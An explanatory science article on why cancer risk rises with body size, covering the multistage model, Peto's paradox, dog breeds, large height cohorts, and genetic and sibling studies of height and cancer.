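# Cancer risk and body size in people and dog breeds

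## Why a larger body should mean more cancer

In cancer, some of the body's cells divide without restraint and spread into other tissues. The risk depends on age, smoking, inheritance and many other factors, including body size. Taller people develop cancer somewhat more often than shorter people, and cancer accounts for a larger share of deaths in large dog breeds than in small ones. Yet elephants and whales, which have far more cells than any person or dog, do not get cancer nearly in proportion to their size. The usual explanation of both facts begins with the changes that build up in a single cell.

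### Mutations in body cells

An animal grows from one fertilised egg by repeated cell division, and a complex animal ends up with millions to quadrillions of cells, according to *Cancer risk across mammals* (Vincze et al., 2022). A dividing cell copies its DNA, and a few errors remain. DNA also suffers chemical damage between divisions, which cells sometimes repair wrongly. Biologists call the resulting changes somatic mutations. A somatic mutation affects only the cell in which it arose and that cell's descendants, unlike an inherited mutation, which is present in every cell from the start.

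Somatic mutations build up steadily with age. *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale* (Lawson, Abascal and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA sequencing of cheek swabs from 1,042 volunteers, which showed that a cell in the lining of the mouth gains about 18 single-letter changes a year and that the total rises linearly with age. Rates differ between tissues. *Somatic mutations and clonal evolution in normal tissues and cancer development* (Yoshida, 2026) lists about 14 to 17 a year for blood stem cells, about 44 for the colon and 17 for neurons. Neurons do not divide, so copying errors cannot explain all of these mutations, although the simplest theory of cancer counts mutations per division.

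Most of these changes are harmless. Those that move a cell a step towards cancer are called driver mutations, and they usually occur in one of two kinds of gene. Tumour suppressor genes restrain cell division or cause damaged cells to die. A cell has two copies of each, and generally loses the protection only when both fail. The other kind of gene promotes growth, and a mutation in just one copy can make it overactive, turning it into an oncogene.

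Retinoblastoma, a rare eye cancer of early childhood, develops when a cell in the growing retina loses both copies of a single suppressor gene. In *The real war on cancer*, the evolutionary biologist Leonard Nunney (2012) calculates that one such gene is enough protection for a tissue that has fewer than about 10 million cells and more or less stops dividing once it has grown. Larger tissues, or those whose cells keep dividing, need more protection. From here on, cancer suppression means all the inherited mechanisms that stop cells from becoming cancerous or remove those that do, including suppressor genes, DNA repair and the immune system.

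A body can lose millions of cells without harm, but one faulty cell can kill it by multiplying, even if trillions of others are healthy. A cell that has lost its controls passes its faults to its descendants, and the surrounding tissue supplies them with food and oxygen. Further mutations arise among them, and the variants that divide fastest or best survive immune attack become the most common. Nunney points out that a tumour can evolve in this way within one lifetime, while the body's inherited defences change only over generations of animals.

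### The multistage model

In the early 1950s Carl Nordling, and then Peter Armitage and Richard Doll, noticed that death rates from many cancers climb very steeply with age. They proposed that a cell needs several separate changes before it becomes cancerous. This is the multistage model: a cancer starts when one cell has collected a full set of driver mutations. Its simplest form, as Nunney (2024), in *The effect of body size and inbreeding on cancer mortality*, gives it, is

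p ≈ C(ukT)^M

where

- p is the probability of cancer by a given age,
- C is the number of cells at risk,
- u is the chance of a particular driver mutation at each cell division,
- k is the number of divisions a year,
- T is the age in years, and
- M is the number of driver mutations that the cancer requires.

Over T years, a cell and the descendants that replace it go through kT divisions, so the chance that this lineage carries one particular driver mutation is roughly ukT. The chance that it carries all M driver mutations is roughly (ukT)^M. Any of the C cells could acquire the full set, so the approximation multiplies this chance by C. It holds while p is small. *Resolving Peto’s paradox* (Nunney, 2020) also gives the full formula, 1 − {1 − [1 − exp(−ukT)]^M}^C, which can never exceed 1.

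An example with invented numbers shows how differently size and time affect cancer risk. A tissue has 10 million cells that divide 10 times a year for 10 years. Each driver mutation has a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring per division, so ukT is 0.001. The cancer needs three driver mutations.

| Case | Calculation | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10,000,000 × 0.001³ | 1% |
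| Twice as many cells | 20,000,000 × 0.001³ | 2% |
| Twice as many years | 10,000,000 × 0.002³ | 8% |

Doubling C doubles the risk, but doubling T multiplies it by 2^M, because each of the M mutations has had twice as long to occur. The full formula gives 7.7% for the last row, so the approximation is already becoming inaccurate there. Lynch (2025), in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*, uses a sixth power, so doubling lifespan multiplies the risk by 64, while doubling body mass still only doubles it.

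M is estimated from how steeply cancer rates rise with age. If the total probability grows as T^M, the yearly rate of new cases grows as T^(M−1). Armitage and Doll found that death rates from cancers of the stomach, colon, pancreas and some other organs rose as roughly the fifth or sixth power of age, which implies six or seven mutations. More recent estimates of the human average are lower, and Nunney cites a conservative one of about four.

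The formula leaves out the growth of mutant cells before cancer, which biologists can now observe directly. A cell with one driver mutation often multiplies into a small patch, or clone, long before any cancer appears. Lawson and colleagues estimate that 10–20% of cheek cells in older people carry a driver mutation, yet almost none of those people have mouth cancer. *Beyond mutation burden*, a 2026 article, takes such findings as a sign that mutations alone cannot explain cancer and that the state of the surrounding tissue matters too. Lawson and colleagues see no conflict with the multistage model, since early versions of it already included growing clones. A clone of 100 cells is 100 times as likely as a single cell to produce the next mutation. Nunney accounts for this by raising the mutation rate, and C remains a plain multiplier.

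The weak point in the argument about body size is the assumption that only C changes. If cells in larger bodies also divide more often, k rises with C, and size will raise cancer risk by more than cell number alone would. If larger bodies suppress cancer better, M is higher or u is lower, and size may have no effect on risk.

### Peto's puzzle

The British epidemiologist Richard Peto drew attention to that last possibility in 1977, in *Epidemiology, multistage models, and short-term mutagenicity tests*. He estimated that a man's body contains 1,000 times the number of cells in a mouse's, and that a man's lifespan is 30 or more times a mouse's. Yet he wrote that their chances of carcinoma (cancer of the tissues that line organs and surfaces) in the wild seemed "not vastly different".

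With Peto's figures in the formula and M at 4, a man's cancer risk should be 1,000 × 30⁴, or 810 million, times that of a mouse. With M at 6, it should be about 730 billion times as high. Peto asked whether human stem cells could be a billion or a trillion times more "cancer proof" than those of mice, and called the idea "biologically pretty implausible". He presumed that the answer had something to do with our evolved ability to grow big and live long.

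A probability cannot exceed 1, so the comparison makes more sense as a thought experiment about mice. Nunney started with a hypothetical mouse that had a 1% lifetime risk each of bowel, liver and oesophageal cancer. He then increased its weight to 60 kg and its lifespan to 80 years without changing its defences against cancer. The calculated risk of each cancer was 100%.

Peto's paradox is that cancer does not rise across species in proportion to their number of cells and length of life. Some biologists have taken it to mean that size and cancer have no connection. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto’s paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, tested that version, found more cancer in larger species and declared the paradox false. Compton, Vincze and colleagues (2025), in *Paradoxical indeed*, replied that Peto had never claimed a complete lack of association. Their argument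 is the stronger one, because Peto asked why an expected billionfold difference in cancer risk does not appear, and a modest increase with size does not explain its absence.

The usual answer is that larger species evolved stronger cancer suppression, because inherited variants that prevent cancer are an advantage when the disease would otherwise kill animals before they breed. For example, Paniagua and Joyce (2026), in *Insights into a long life without cancer*, discuss recent evidence that bowhead whale cells are unusually good at maintaining their DNA. It is less certain that cancer itself caused such improvements. Thomas (2026), in *Défenses anticancer*, describes a reassessment of the best-known "anticancer" mechanisms, most of which also serve development, reproduction and tissue repair. On that view, large animals' cells are still better protected than a mouse's, but mainly as a by-product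 of good general maintenance.

### People, breeds and species

Evidence about size and cancer comes from comparisons at different levels, and readers can easily misapply a result from one level to another.

Within a human population, taller people get more cancer. Nunney cites a pooled analysis of 11 large studies in which each additional 10 cm of height was associated with about 10% more risk in men and 14% more in women. Because tall and short people interbreed, they share a gene pool, so on average they should have the same cancer suppression. The multistage model therefore applies with little adjustment, since C differs between tall and short people but M does not.

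Among dog breeds, the share of deaths due to cancer rises with weight up to about 30–40 kg and then levels off. Nunney quotes American records in which it ranges from 4% in the miniature pinscher to 55% in the Bernese mountain dog. He expects breeds to have much the same cancer suppression because they are one species with a recent common origin, but he also likens them to small isolated populations, in which harmful variants can become common by chance. If breeds can diverge in this way, they could in principle also evolve different levels of suppression. According to the adaptive lag hypothesis, large modern breeds have more cancer because their suppression has not yet evolved to match their size.

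Across species, cancer rises only weakly with size, or not at all, depending on the animals and the statistical method. Even where larger species have more cancer, they have less than their size alone would predict. Species have separate gene pools and have had far longer than dog breeds to evolve different defences, so C, T and suppression all differ between a mouse and a whale. We therefore have no reason to expect tall people to have little cancer because whales do, or to treat the high rate in large dogs as refuting Peto.

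### How researchers express the risk

The figures for people and dogs also measure different things. A relative risk is the probability of cancer in one group divided by the probability in another over the same period. For height, Nunney defines it as the risk 5 cm above a given height divided by the risk 5 cm below it. If 20 in 100 women of one height develop cancer over some period, a relative risk of 1.14 means that about 23 in 100 women who are 10 cm taller will develop it.

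Studies that follow people for years more often report a hazard ratio. The hazard is the rate at which new cases appear among people who have not yet had the disease, and the hazard ratio compares that rate between groups. It suits long studies because participants join at different ages, and some die of other causes or drop out. For height, the hazard ratio per 10 cm is the factor by which the rate of new cancers changes with each additional 10 cm. These factors multiply, so a ratio of 1.10 per 10 cm becomes 1.21 over 20 cm.

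For an uncommon disease, the relative risk and the hazard ratio are almost equal, but they diverge as the disease becomes more common. Suppose one group has twice the hazard of another. If 1% of the comparison group fall ill, about 2% of the high-risk group will, so the relative risk is also close to 2. If 60% of the comparison group fall ill, 84% of the high-risk group will, so the relative risk is only 1.4.

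Most of the dog evidence instead uses the cancer share of deaths, which is the proportion of a breed's recorded deaths that owners or vets attributed to cancer. This share can change even when the rate of cancer deaths doesn't. If 3 in 100 dogs of a breed die of cancer each year and 7 in 100 die of something else, the cancer share is 30%. If the other deaths halved and cancer deaths stayed the same, the share would rise to 46%. Partly for this reason, Nunney removed accidental deaths from the American records, since they made up more than a tenth of the total, varied between breeds and occurred mostly in young dogs.

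Lifespan also affects the share, because large breeds die younger and fewer of their dogs reach the ages at which cancer is common. Under the formula, for a cancer that needs four driver mutations, a breed that lives 10 years has slightly less than half the lifetime risk of an equally heavy breed that lives 12 years.

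## Studies that followed tall and short people

Studies of people can compare rates of new cancer cases instead of relying on shares of deaths. In a cohort study, researchers record the heights of a large group of adults who have not had cancer, then compare the rates of new cases among taller and shorter people over the following years. The group must be very large because most adults of the same sex are within 10 or 15 cm of each other in height and the expected differences in risk are small. Cohorts from Britain, South Korea and Sweden each include more than a million people, and in all three, taller people had higher rates of most cancers.

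### Three large cohorts

The Million Women Study recruited British women between 1996 and 2001, when the health service invited them for breast screening. In *Height and cancer incidence in the Million Women Study*, Green, Cairns and colleagues (2011) followed 1,297,124 of them for a median of 9.4 years. The women were 56 years old on average at the start, and 97,376 developed cancer. Each additional 10 cm of height was associated with a 16% higher rate of cancer (hazard ratio 1.16, 95% confidence interval 1.14 to 1.17). The tallest group averaged 174 cm and the shortest 153 cm. The tallest group's cancer rate was 37% higher, which is almost exactly what a 16% increase per 10 cm compounds to over 21 cm.

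The women reported their own heights, so family doctors measured 3,762 of them and the researchers used the measured averages to correct the results. The researchers also adjusted for other differences by comparing women who were alike in those respects. Taller women were wealthier, drank more and had fewer children, but they smoked less and were less often obese. The ratio was 1.14 after adjusting only for age and region, and 1.16 after also adjusting for wealth, smoking, alcohol, body-mass index, exercise and reproductive history, so these factors do not explain the link.

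Choi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Adult height in relation to risk of cancer*, used records from South Korea's public health insurer, which gives adults standard medical examinations. The cohort was 22,809,722 men and women examined between 2009 and 2012, of whom 765,651 developed cancer by 2015. The hazard ratio was 1.09 per 5 cm of height, or about 1.19 per 10 cm. Older Koreans are shorter because nutrition changed so much over the generations, so the researchers ranked people by height within their own sex and age group. The tallest fifth were about 15 cm taller on average than the shortest fifth and had a 28% higher rate of cancer. This is equivalent to about 17% per 10 cm, close to the British result.

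The Korean study is the largest of the three but not the most careful. It followed people for only about five years, and it adjusted for smoking, alcohol, exercise, weight and diabetes but not for income or education. Its recruitment figures are inconsistent, starting with 17.4 million people and ending with 22.8 million after exclusions. The numbers of people and cancers in its five height groups match the stated totals, but the ratio for lymphoma in the tallest fifth is 1.53 in a table and 1.42 in the text.

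The Swedish study followed people for much longer, about 19 years per person. Radkiewicz, Edgren and colleagues (2025), in *Body height and the excess cancer risk in men*, took the heights of 6,156,659 adults from military, maternity and passport records and matched them to the national cancer register for 1960 to 2011. They counted 285,778 cancers of types that both sexes get, leaving out breast, ovarian and prostate cancer. They could adjust only for year of birth and education because they had no data on smoking, alcohol or diet for most people. Many of the passport heights were self-reported and rounded to the nearest 10 cm, which would tend to weaken a real association.

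Green and colleagues also combined their result with those of ten earlier cohorts from Europe, North America, Asia and Australasia. The overall ratio was 1.14 per 10 cm, and it varied little between regions, although the average height in these groups ranged from 155 to 179 cm. An extra 10 cm therefore seems to raise cancer risk by about the same proportion in short and tall populations.

### Which cancers rise with height

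In Sweden, 27 of the 39 cancers that Radkiewicz and colleagues examined became more common with height. Among the British women, risk rose with height for 15 of 17 cancer sites, and ten of those increases were unlikely to be due to chance. The table compares some of the main cancers. The Korean figures compare the tallest fifth with the shortest, a gap of about 15 cm, so they should be larger than the others if the effect of height is the same.

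| Cancer | British women, per 10 cm | Sweden, per 10 cm | Korea, tallest against shortest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 1.32 | 1.31 | 1.30 |
| Kidney | 1.29 | 1.23 | 1.56 |
| Colon | 1.25 | 1.18 | 1.26 (with rectum) |
| Brain and nervous system | 1.20 | 1.19 (brain only) | 1.24 |
| Breast | 1.17 | not studied | 1.45 |
| Pancreas | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.22 |
| Lung | 1.03 | 1.09 | 1.31 |
| Stomach | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.11 |

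Melanoma, kidney cancer, colon cancer and blood cancers all rise clearly with height in all three countries. Acute myeloid leukaemia rose by 27% per 10 cm in Sweden, and leukaemias as a group rose by 26% in the British women. Radkiewicz and colleagues suggest that skin and blood stand out because taller people have more of both, and because cells in both tissues keep dividing throughout life. In the multistage model, that would mean a larger C in tissues where k is already high. The idea is plausible, but they did not count anyone's cells. A proper test has to compare the ratios predicted from cell numbers with the observed ones.

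Stomach cancer is the main exception. In Sweden the risk fell by 6% for each extra 10 cm of height, the only clear fall among the 39 cancers. The risk hardly changed with height in the British women, and it rose slightly in Korea. If taller people get more cancer because they have more cells, their risk of stomach cancer should also be higher, so either the theory is incomplete or something else is lowering the figures.

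### How smoking and infection can hide an effect

A strong cause of cancer, such as smoking, can make the relative effect of height look small by raising the baseline rate. Green and colleagues found that the rate of smoking-related cancers, which include cancers of the lung, mouth, stomach and pancreas, rose by 17% per 10 cm of height among women who had never smoked, but by only 5% among current smokers. Current smokers had 599 of these cancers per 100,000 women a year, compared with 176 among never-smokers. Five per cent of 599 and 17% of 176 are both about 30, so an extra 10 cm of height was associated with about 30 more cases per 100,000 women a year in either group.

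This fits poorly with the simplest version of the multistage model, in which C multiplies the whole risk, including any part due to smoking, so height should raise a smoker's risk by the same percentage as anyone else's. Shorter smokers may smoke more, which could explain the difference, because the comparison was not adjusted for the number of cigarettes. For cancers with no strong connection to smoking, the ratio was nearly the same in smokers (1.17) and never-smokers (1.18), as the model predicts.

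A cause of cancer that is more common among short people can also hide the effect of height. Radkiewicz and colleagues suspect this happens with cancers in which smoking, alcohol or poor hygiene plays a large part, because children in poorer families tend to grow up shorter and are more exposed to such risks later. Infection with *Helicobacter pylori*, a stomach bacterium, is a major cause of stomach cancer and spreads most easily in poor, crowded homes.

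Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 cm of height raises the risk of stomach cancer by 15% and that infection with the bacterium triples it. Half of the shorter group are infected, against 35% of a group 10 cm taller. If an uninfected short person has a risk of 1, the shorter group's average risk is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3, or 2. The taller group's is 1.15 × (0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 3), or 1.96. The risk of stomach cancer would appear to fall slightly with height, even though height raised everyone's risk.

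Evidence from Korea gives some support for this. The share of people there with *H. pylori* fell from 67% in 1998 to 54% in 2011. An earlier Korean study found no clear link between height and stomach cancer, while Choi and colleagues, who studied a younger generation, found a weak one. Their sample was also far larger, so they may have found the link for that reason and not because infection had fallen. For liver cancer, the bias seems to have run in the opposite direction. In the earlier study, the apparent effect of height became much smaller after the researchers adjusted for hepatitis B infection. Choi and colleagues had no data on hepatitis, and they advise caution about the small increase in liver cancer risk they found in taller people.

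Short people smoke more than tall people in some populations but not in others. In the British cohort, 23% of the shortest women smoked, compared with 19% of the tallest, but in Korea the tallest fifth smoked slightly more than the shortest. In Sweden, lung cancer risk rose by 17% per 10 cm of height in women and by only 4% in men. Radkiewicz and colleagues point to research showing that smoking has been less closely tied to social class among Swedish women than among Swedish men, which would make the effect of height easier to see in women.

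### How much of men's extra risk is due to height

Men get more cancer than women at most of the sites that both sexes share. In the Swedish cohort, this was true of 33 of the 39 cancers. Swedish men averaged 179 cm and women 165 cm, so height might explain some of the difference. To find out how much, Radkiewicz and colleagues used mediation analysis, which here divides the effect of sex on cancer risk into the part that passes through height and the part that does not.

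The calculation first estimates the total effect, which is how much more cancer people would have if all of them were men than if all were women. It then estimates the indirect effect, which is how much less cancer men would have if their heights were distributed like women's and nothing else about them changed. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives the proportion of the difference between the sexes that height explains.

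| Cancer | Men's rate divided by women's | The same at equal height | Proportion explained by height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larynx | 6.08 | 5.94 | 0.5% |
| Urinary tract, except kidney | 3.49 | 3.09 | 5% |
| Rectum | 1.64 | 1.44 | 21% |
| Kidney | 1.78 | 1.35 | 41% |
| Non-Hodgkin lymphoma | 1.47 | 1.21 | 47% |
| Pancreas | 1.15 | 1.00 | 89% |
| Colon | 1.18 | 0.95 | 128% |
| Melanoma | 1.06 | 0.73 | 802% |

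A proportion above 100% means that height accounts for more than the whole difference between men and women. Men's rate of colon cancer is 18% higher than women's, but at equal height it would be 5% lower. Removing the height difference takes 23 percentage points from an excess of 18, and 23 is 128% of 18. The published proportions come from differences in cancer-free survival, so this calculation does not reproduce all of them as closely. Something other than height protects men slightly from colon cancer, or puts women at more risk, and men's greater height more than cancels that advantage.

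The 802% for melanoma is huge and unstable, with a confidence interval from 439% to 1,166%, because it comes from dividing by men's excess, which was only 6%. The figures are more useful for cancers with a moderate excess in men, such as kidney cancer, brain cancer and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, where height accounted for about 40–50% of the excess. Height explained almost none of the excess for cancer of the larynx, where men's rate was six times women's and smoking and drinking are the main causes.

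These proportions cover only 28 of the 39 cancers. Radkiewicz and colleagues reasonably left out the other 11, because the calculation makes no sense when women's rate is equal or higher, or when the cancer does not become more common with height. The results therefore come only from cancers for which height could have explained some of men's higher risk. Thyroid cancer, one of those left out, does become more common with height, but Swedish men had only about a third of women's rate of the common type, and at equal height they would have had about a quarter.

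An earlier and much smaller study, cited in *Pooled cohort study on height and risk of cancer and cancer death*, attributed more than 30% of men's excess in total cancer, compared with women, to height. *Sex differences in cancer incidence*, an analysis of the UK Biobank, a long-running study of British volunteers, found that adjusting for established risk factors shrank the differences between men and women only a little, leaving much of the gap unexplained. I think it is too early, though, to accept the Swedish conclusion that height affects cancer risk through the number of cells.

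 The same proportions would appear if growth hormones, rather than extra cells, did the damage.

Cancer risk also seems to rise slightly more with height in women than in men. In the meta-analysis by Green and colleagues, the ratio per 10 cm was 1.15 for women and 1.10 for men, although the gap could be due to chance once they removed their own cohort. The Korean ratios per 5 cm were 1.11 for women and 1.05 for men. *The association between body height and cancer*, which used the records of 784,192 German outpatients, reports ratios per 10 cm of 1.11 for women and 1.06 for men. *Does insulin-like growth factor moderate the association between height and risk* reports a tiny difference in the UK Biobank, where men's ratio per 5 cm was 0.99 times women's.

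Men's heavier smoking may partly explain why the link between height and cancer is stronger in women. In Sweden, the risks of kidney cancer, brain cancer and acute myeloid leukaemia rose with height by almost the same percentage in both sexes, while lung cancer risk rose much more in women. But smoking cannot be the whole reason. Choi and colleagues found generally larger ratios in women whether or not they smoked, and in Sweden colon cancer risk rose by 24% per 10 cm of height in women and 14% in men.

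### Extra cases per thousand people

If 100 of 1,000 people would get cancer over some period, a ratio of 1.10 means about 110 of 1,000 people who are 10 cm taller would get it. With the British women's ratio of 1.16, about 115 would. The other 885 or 890 would not get cancer in that period at either height.

In the British cohort, about 75 in every 1,000 women developed cancer during the study, so 1,000 women who were 10 cm taller would have had roughly 12 more cases. About five of those would be breast cancer, which was by far the most common cancer, with 30 cases per 1,000 women. Melanoma had the largest relative increase, at 32%, but fewer than 3 in 1,000 women developed it, so the increase would add less than one case.

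These rates vary greatly with age. Among the German outpatients, women aged 50 or under had 4.8 new cancers per 1,000 a year if they were no taller than 160 cm, and 6.2 if they were over 180 cm. For women over 70, the figures were 16.6 and 26.8, though the last figure is probably imprecise because few women that age are so tall. Men over 70 had 38.9 cases per 1,000 a year at 165 cm or less and 43.4 at 176–185 cm, and the rate was no higher among taller men.

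Average height in Europe rose by about 1 cm per decade during the twentieth century. Green and colleagues calculate that this could have made cancer 10–15% more common than if heights had stayed the same, assuming the effect of height does not depend on other changes over the same period. The extra cancer may not shorten taller people's lives overall, because they are less likely to die of heart disease and stroke.

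### What following people cannot settle

Height can't be assigned at random, so tall and short adults may differ in other ways too. Childhood nutrition is the hardest of these differences to account for. Well-fed children grow taller and have higher levels of insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1), a hormone that promotes growth and cell division. If IGF-1 raised cancer risk by itself, tall people would get more cancer even if their extra cells made no difference. None of the three cohorts recorded what people ate as children.

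*Postnatal determinants of testicular germ cell tumor by histological subtypes* compared 355 men who had testicular cancer with men who did not, and looked at whether each had grown taller than expected from his parents' heights. The odds of testicular cancer were 47% higher among men who had. Because the comparison accounts for parental height, it suggests that conditions during growth matter as well as inherited height. However, the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 4% to 107%, and testicular cancer may not be typical of other cancers.

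Wealth is less likely to explain the association between height and cancer, at least in Britain. Green and colleagues divided the women in their study into three groups by the deprivation of the area where they lived. The ratio was 1.15 in the least deprived third, 1.18 in the middle and 1.14 in the most deprived. If wealth produced the whole association, the association should have largely disappeared within each group. A measure of adult circumstances could still miss differences in childhood, as could education in the Swedish study.

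Better-off people may also see doctors more readily and have more of their cancers found. This could matter for melanoma, which people can have for some time without noticing, and for thyroid cancer, which had the highest ratio in Korea (1.18 per 5 cm). But better diagnosis should raise recorded cases more than deaths, and in the meta-analysis, studies of deaths gave much the same result as studies of new cases. So diagnosis may inflate the ratio for some cancers without explaining the general pattern.

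The World Cancer Research Fund, a network of cancer charities, asks a panel of scientists to grade this kind of evidence. In *Height and birthweight and the risk of cancer* (2018), the panel graded the evidence of a causal connection with height "convincing" for cancers of the bowel, breast and ovary, a grade it reserves for conclusions that new studies are unlikely to change. It graded the evidence "probable" for melanoma and cancers of the pancreas, womb lining, prostate and kidney. It reached no conclusion for cancers of the lung, stomach, bladder and several other sites, which fits the mixed results for cancers that depend heavily on smoking or infection.

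Larger Asian studies show a significant rise in bowel cancer with height, although the panel did not find one when it looked at Asian studies alone. Choi and colleagues found a 26% higher rate in the tallest fifth of Koreans. *Adult Height and Risk of Colorectal Cancer* pooled ten Japanese cohorts with 390,063 people and found rates 23% higher in the tallest men and 21% higher in the tallest women than in the shortest.

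The panel calls the link between height and cancer causal in the sense that height is a marker of the genes, hormones and nutrition that make people grow. It considers height itself unlikely to affect cancer directly. The mechanisms it lists for bowel cancer include extra cells, growth hormones and a longer intestine, but it does not say how much each contributes.

In the charity's newest assessment, reported in *Early life exposures and cancer in adulthood* (Gordon-Dseagu, Croker and colleagues, 2026), its panel found strong evidence that being taller from childhood to adolescence modestly increases breast cancer risk, and that having more body fat at those ages modestly decreases it. A heavier child's later risk therefore doesn't depend only on having more cells. Separating the effects of height, hormones and nutrition requires other methods, such as comparing people by inherited genetic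 variants that affect height.

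## Genes, siblings and growth disorders as natural experiments

Researchers can't assign people to be tall or short, but inheritance does something similar. A parent has two copies of almost every gene and passes one of them to each child at random. A child therefore inherits a height-increasing variant by chance, regardless of the family's wealth or diet. Mendelian randomisation uses such variants to test whether a trait, such as height, causes a disease. If being tall leads to cancer, people who inherited more height-increasing variants should get cancer more often.

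### How genetic variants stand in for height

Geneticists compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people to find genetic variants whose carriers are slightly taller on average. They then check whether these carriers also have more cancer. Dividing a variant's effect on cancer by its effect on height gives an estimate of how height affects cancer risk. To use invented numbers, if a variant adds 2 mm to height and raises the odds of cancer by 0.2%, then an extra 10 cm, which is 50 times as much, should multiply the odds by 1.002^50, or about 1.105.

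A single genetic variant affects height far too little for researchers to measure its link with cancer reliably, so they combine hundreds or thousands of variants. They either average the estimates from each variant, giving the most precise ones the most weight, or add up each person's variants into a score that predicts height.

These studies usually report odds ratios. The odds of cancer are the number of people who have had it divided by the number who have not. If 100 in 1,000 people have had cancer, the odds are 100 to 900. With an odds ratio of 1.10, the odds become 110 to 900, or about 109 in 1,000 people.

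The method depends on three assumptions:

- The variants affect height.
- Nothing that influences cancer, such as wealth or region, also makes the variants more common.
- The variants affect cancer only through height.

Researchers can check directly that the variants affect height. The assumption that the variants are unrelated to wealth and region is less secure, because a child's variants are drawn at random only from the parents' variants, which are not a random sample of those in the whole population.

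*Taller height and risk of coronary heart disease and cancer* (Howe, Brumpton and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways in which genetic studies of height can mislead. Height variants may be more common in some regions, where people may also be richer or smoke less. Tall people may tend to have children with partners who are tall or well educated, so their children inherit height variants together with other advantages. Parents' variants can also affect how they bring up a child, even if the child does not inherit them. These problems have affected earlier genetic studies, which suggested that being taller led to more education. The estimated effect became much smaller when researchers compared siblings.

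### Results from unrelated people

In *Height and overall cancer risk and mortality*, a genetic study of UK Biobank volunteers, Ong, An and colleagues (2018) found 2,059 variants that together explained about 11% of the differences in height among the volunteers. They then compared 46,155 people who had had cancer with 264,638 who had not. Each additional 9 cm of genetically predicted height raised the odds of cancer by 10% (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 1.07 to 1.13).

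The ratio was 1.14 in women and 1.06 in men, or about 1.15 and 1.06 per 10 cm, compared with 1.15 and 1.10 in the cohort studies. The genetic estimate is therefore the same for women and slightly lower for men, although the difference for men could be due to chance.

Ong and colleagues also studied 6,998 people who had died of cancer, and found an odds ratio of 1.09 per 9 cm of height. Better diagnosis in tall people is therefore unlikely to explain the result. The researchers then dropped every variant associated with smoking, weight, alcohol, or tea and coffee drinking. This left 1,267 variants, and the odds ratio for new cancers fell only to 1.08.

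Estimates for individual cancers are less precise. Khankari, Shu and colleagues (2016), in *Association between Adult Height and Risk of Colorectal, Lung, and Prostate Cancer*, used up to 423 genetic variants associated with height and compared their results with those of earlier cohort studies.

| Cancer | Cases in the genetic analysis | Genetic odds ratio per 10 cm (95% interval) | Relative risk per 10 cm in cohorts |
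|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 16,003 | 1.19 (1.07–1.33) | 1.17 |
| Colorectal | 5,100 | 1.58 (1.14–2.18) | 1.12 |
| Lung | 12,537 | 1.10 (1.00–1.22) | 1.06 |
| Prostate | 14,160 | 1.03 (0.92–1.15) | 1.07 |

The colorectal figure is probably much too high. It comes from the smallest sample, and other genetic studies have found much smaller effects. *Genome-wide association studies and Mendelian randomization analyses provide insights into the causes* reports an odds ratio of 1.09 per 9.2 cm of height for early-onset colorectal cancer. *Allometric versus traditional body-shape indices and risk of colorectal cancer* reports 1.06 per standard deviation of height for colon cancer in each sex, but alternative methods of calculation gave little support for that estimate.

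Khankari and colleagues found no association between genetically predicted height and prostate cancer, and neither did Ong and colleagues, whose odds ratio was almost exactly 1. Khankari and colleagues suggest that bias may explain the small increase in risk with height in the cohort studies. For example, better-off men may be taller and also have more prostate tests. But the confidence intervals of both genetic studies include an effect as large as the one in the cohorts, so a small real effect is still possible.

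Nearly everyone in these analyses had European ancestry. *Genetically determined height was associated with lung cancer risk* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) compared 7,127 East Asian people with lung cancer and 6,818 without it. Each standard deviation of genetically predicted height raised the odds of lung cancer by 19% (5% to 35%). This effect is larger than the one Khankari and colleagues found, but the genetic score explained only 1–2% of the differences in measured height among 1,146 of the people without cancer. The estimate divides the score's effect on cancer by its small effect on height, so if a few of the variants affect cancer for reasons unrelated to height, the division magnifies the error.

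Wang and colleagues also listed the genes in or nearest to their height variants. These genes included *MYC*, a well-known oncogene, and the genes for IGF-1 and its receptor. A variant in a gene like these could make a child taller and, separately, make cells more likely to become cancerous. That would violate the assumption that the variants affect cancer only through height.

Ong's and Khankari's teams both checked for this problem with Egger regression, which fits a line through the variants' effects on cancer plotted against their effects on height. If the line implies that a variant with no effect on height would still raise cancer risk, the variants must be acting in some other way. Neither team found clear evidence of that. But the method works badly when the variants that add most to height also have the largest separate effects on cancer, and genes for growth signals might well fit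 that pattern.

### Comparing brothers and sisters

Howe and colleagues controlled for family background by comparing siblings. Suppose one parent has one copy of the version of a variant that increases height, and the other parent has none. Each of their children has a 50% chance of inheriting that version. If one brother inherits it and the other does not, that difference is due to chance. Their parents' wealth, ancestry and genes cannot explain it, because the brothers have the same parents.

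The researchers gave each person a height score based on 372 variants and calculated the average score for each group of siblings. They then tested whether people who scored above their own family's average had more cancer than those who scored below it. Families with high scores may differ from families with low scores in other ways, but comparing each person with their own family's average removes those differences.

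The study covered almost 79,000 siblings, with 40,275 from UK Biobank and 38,723 from HUNT, a series of health surveys in one region of Norway. Altogether, 9,047 had had cancer. The table compares the sibling results with those from ordinary Mendelian randomisation in the same people. The figures are odds ratios per standard deviation of height, which is about 6.8 cm in men and 6.2 cm in women.

| Disease and sample | Ordinary method | Comparing siblings |
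|---|---|---|
| Cancer, UK Biobank | 1.12 (1.04–1.20) | 1.21 (1.03–1.42) |
| Cancer, HUNT | 0.99 (0.88–1.12) | 1.12 (0.90–1.39) |
| Cancer, combined | 1.09 (1.02–1.16) | 1.18 (1.03–1.34) |
| Coronary heart disease, combined | 0.90 (0.84–0.96) | 0.86 (0.77–0.97) |

The link between height and cancer did not shrink among siblings, as it should have if family background had produced it. Siblings who inherited one standard deviation more height had 18% higher odds of cancer, with an interval from 3% to 34%.

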